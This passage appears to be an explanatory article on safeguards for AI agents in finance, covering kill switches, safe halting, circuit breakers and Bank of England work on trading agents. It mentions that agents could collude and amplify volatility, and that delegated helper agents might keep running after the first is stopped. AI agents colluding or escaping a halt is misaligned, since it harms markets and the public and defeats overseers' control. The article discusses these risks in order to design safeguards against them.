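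Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm. Suppose an agent is moving $2,000 from a savings account at one bank to a current account at another to cover the rent. If it is halted after the withdrawal but before the deposit, the rent payment fails. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members of the consortium, a group of outside experts, were similarly concerned that kill switches could disrupt critical functions.

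The remedy is to build agents that can stop safely. A well-designed halt would let the agent finish the transfer, or return the money, before it starts anything new. Tomašev and colleagues call for a safe way to resume if the interruption proves unnecessary, and for systems to track the work that agents delegate. If an agent starts ten helpers and each of those starts ten more, 111 programs are running, and stopping the first may leave the other 110 running. Letting tasks finish slows the halt, so designers have to decide which tasks are worth waiting for.

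Circuit breakers don't catch slow harm. If agents raise insurance premiums by 1% a month, premiums are almost 13% higher after a year, but a circuit breaker set to trip on a 5% move in a day never trips. A halt would be the wrong remedy anyway, because people have time to investigate. An insurance regulator could compare premiums with the cost of claims every quarter. It would need cost data from insurers, so this works best where firms already have to report to a regulator or have agreed to share such figures with the platform.

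### What the Bank of England is exploring

The Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability warned in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, that trading agents could amplify volatility if they responded in similar ways to the same triggers (Breeden, 2026). She raised the possibility of safeguards like circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she did not announce a plan to introduce them.

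According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recognised in November that agents could cause harmful surges even when each one worked as intended. A market-wide pause could still help in that case, but a kill switch aimed at a faulty model would not, because no model would be faulty. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, also warned that month that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity.

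The Bank is also working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the BIS to simulate markets in which AI agents manage portfolios. They want to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden said that this work could also examine whether agents' goals could include public aims such as stability. For example, a trading agent might accept a slightly lower profit to avoid selling into a collapsing market. Its owner would lose out to competitors whose agents put profit first, so this would probably require a rule that applied to everyone.

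Breeden considers it unrealistic to have a person approve every action by an agent. That makes automatic limits more important, as well as the ability to establish afterwards which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was allowed to do. Business Quarter lists these three facts among those that financial firms will need to know.

### Waiting for a disaster

Most of the market rules came after crashes, and some took many years. British MPs fear the same will happen with AI. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", Computer Weekly reports. Breeden (2026) rejected that description of the Bank's work in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

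Finance still has some time to adopt safeguards. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions under human control, and 46% let agents act within set limits. Only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The Financial Policy Committee judged that agents still had a limited role in the functions the financial system most depends on, and called for safeguards to increase as agents gain authority. But the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

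A rule adopted early may not fit the failure that occurs. The US already had a market-wide halt in 2010, but the flash crash didn't reach its threshold. Still, it is easier to change a threshold later than to add a shared record. US exchanges began testing pauses for single shares within about a month of the crash, but the audit trail took 14 years. Platforms that expect to need common identities and labels for agents would do well to agree on them while they have few agents to convert.
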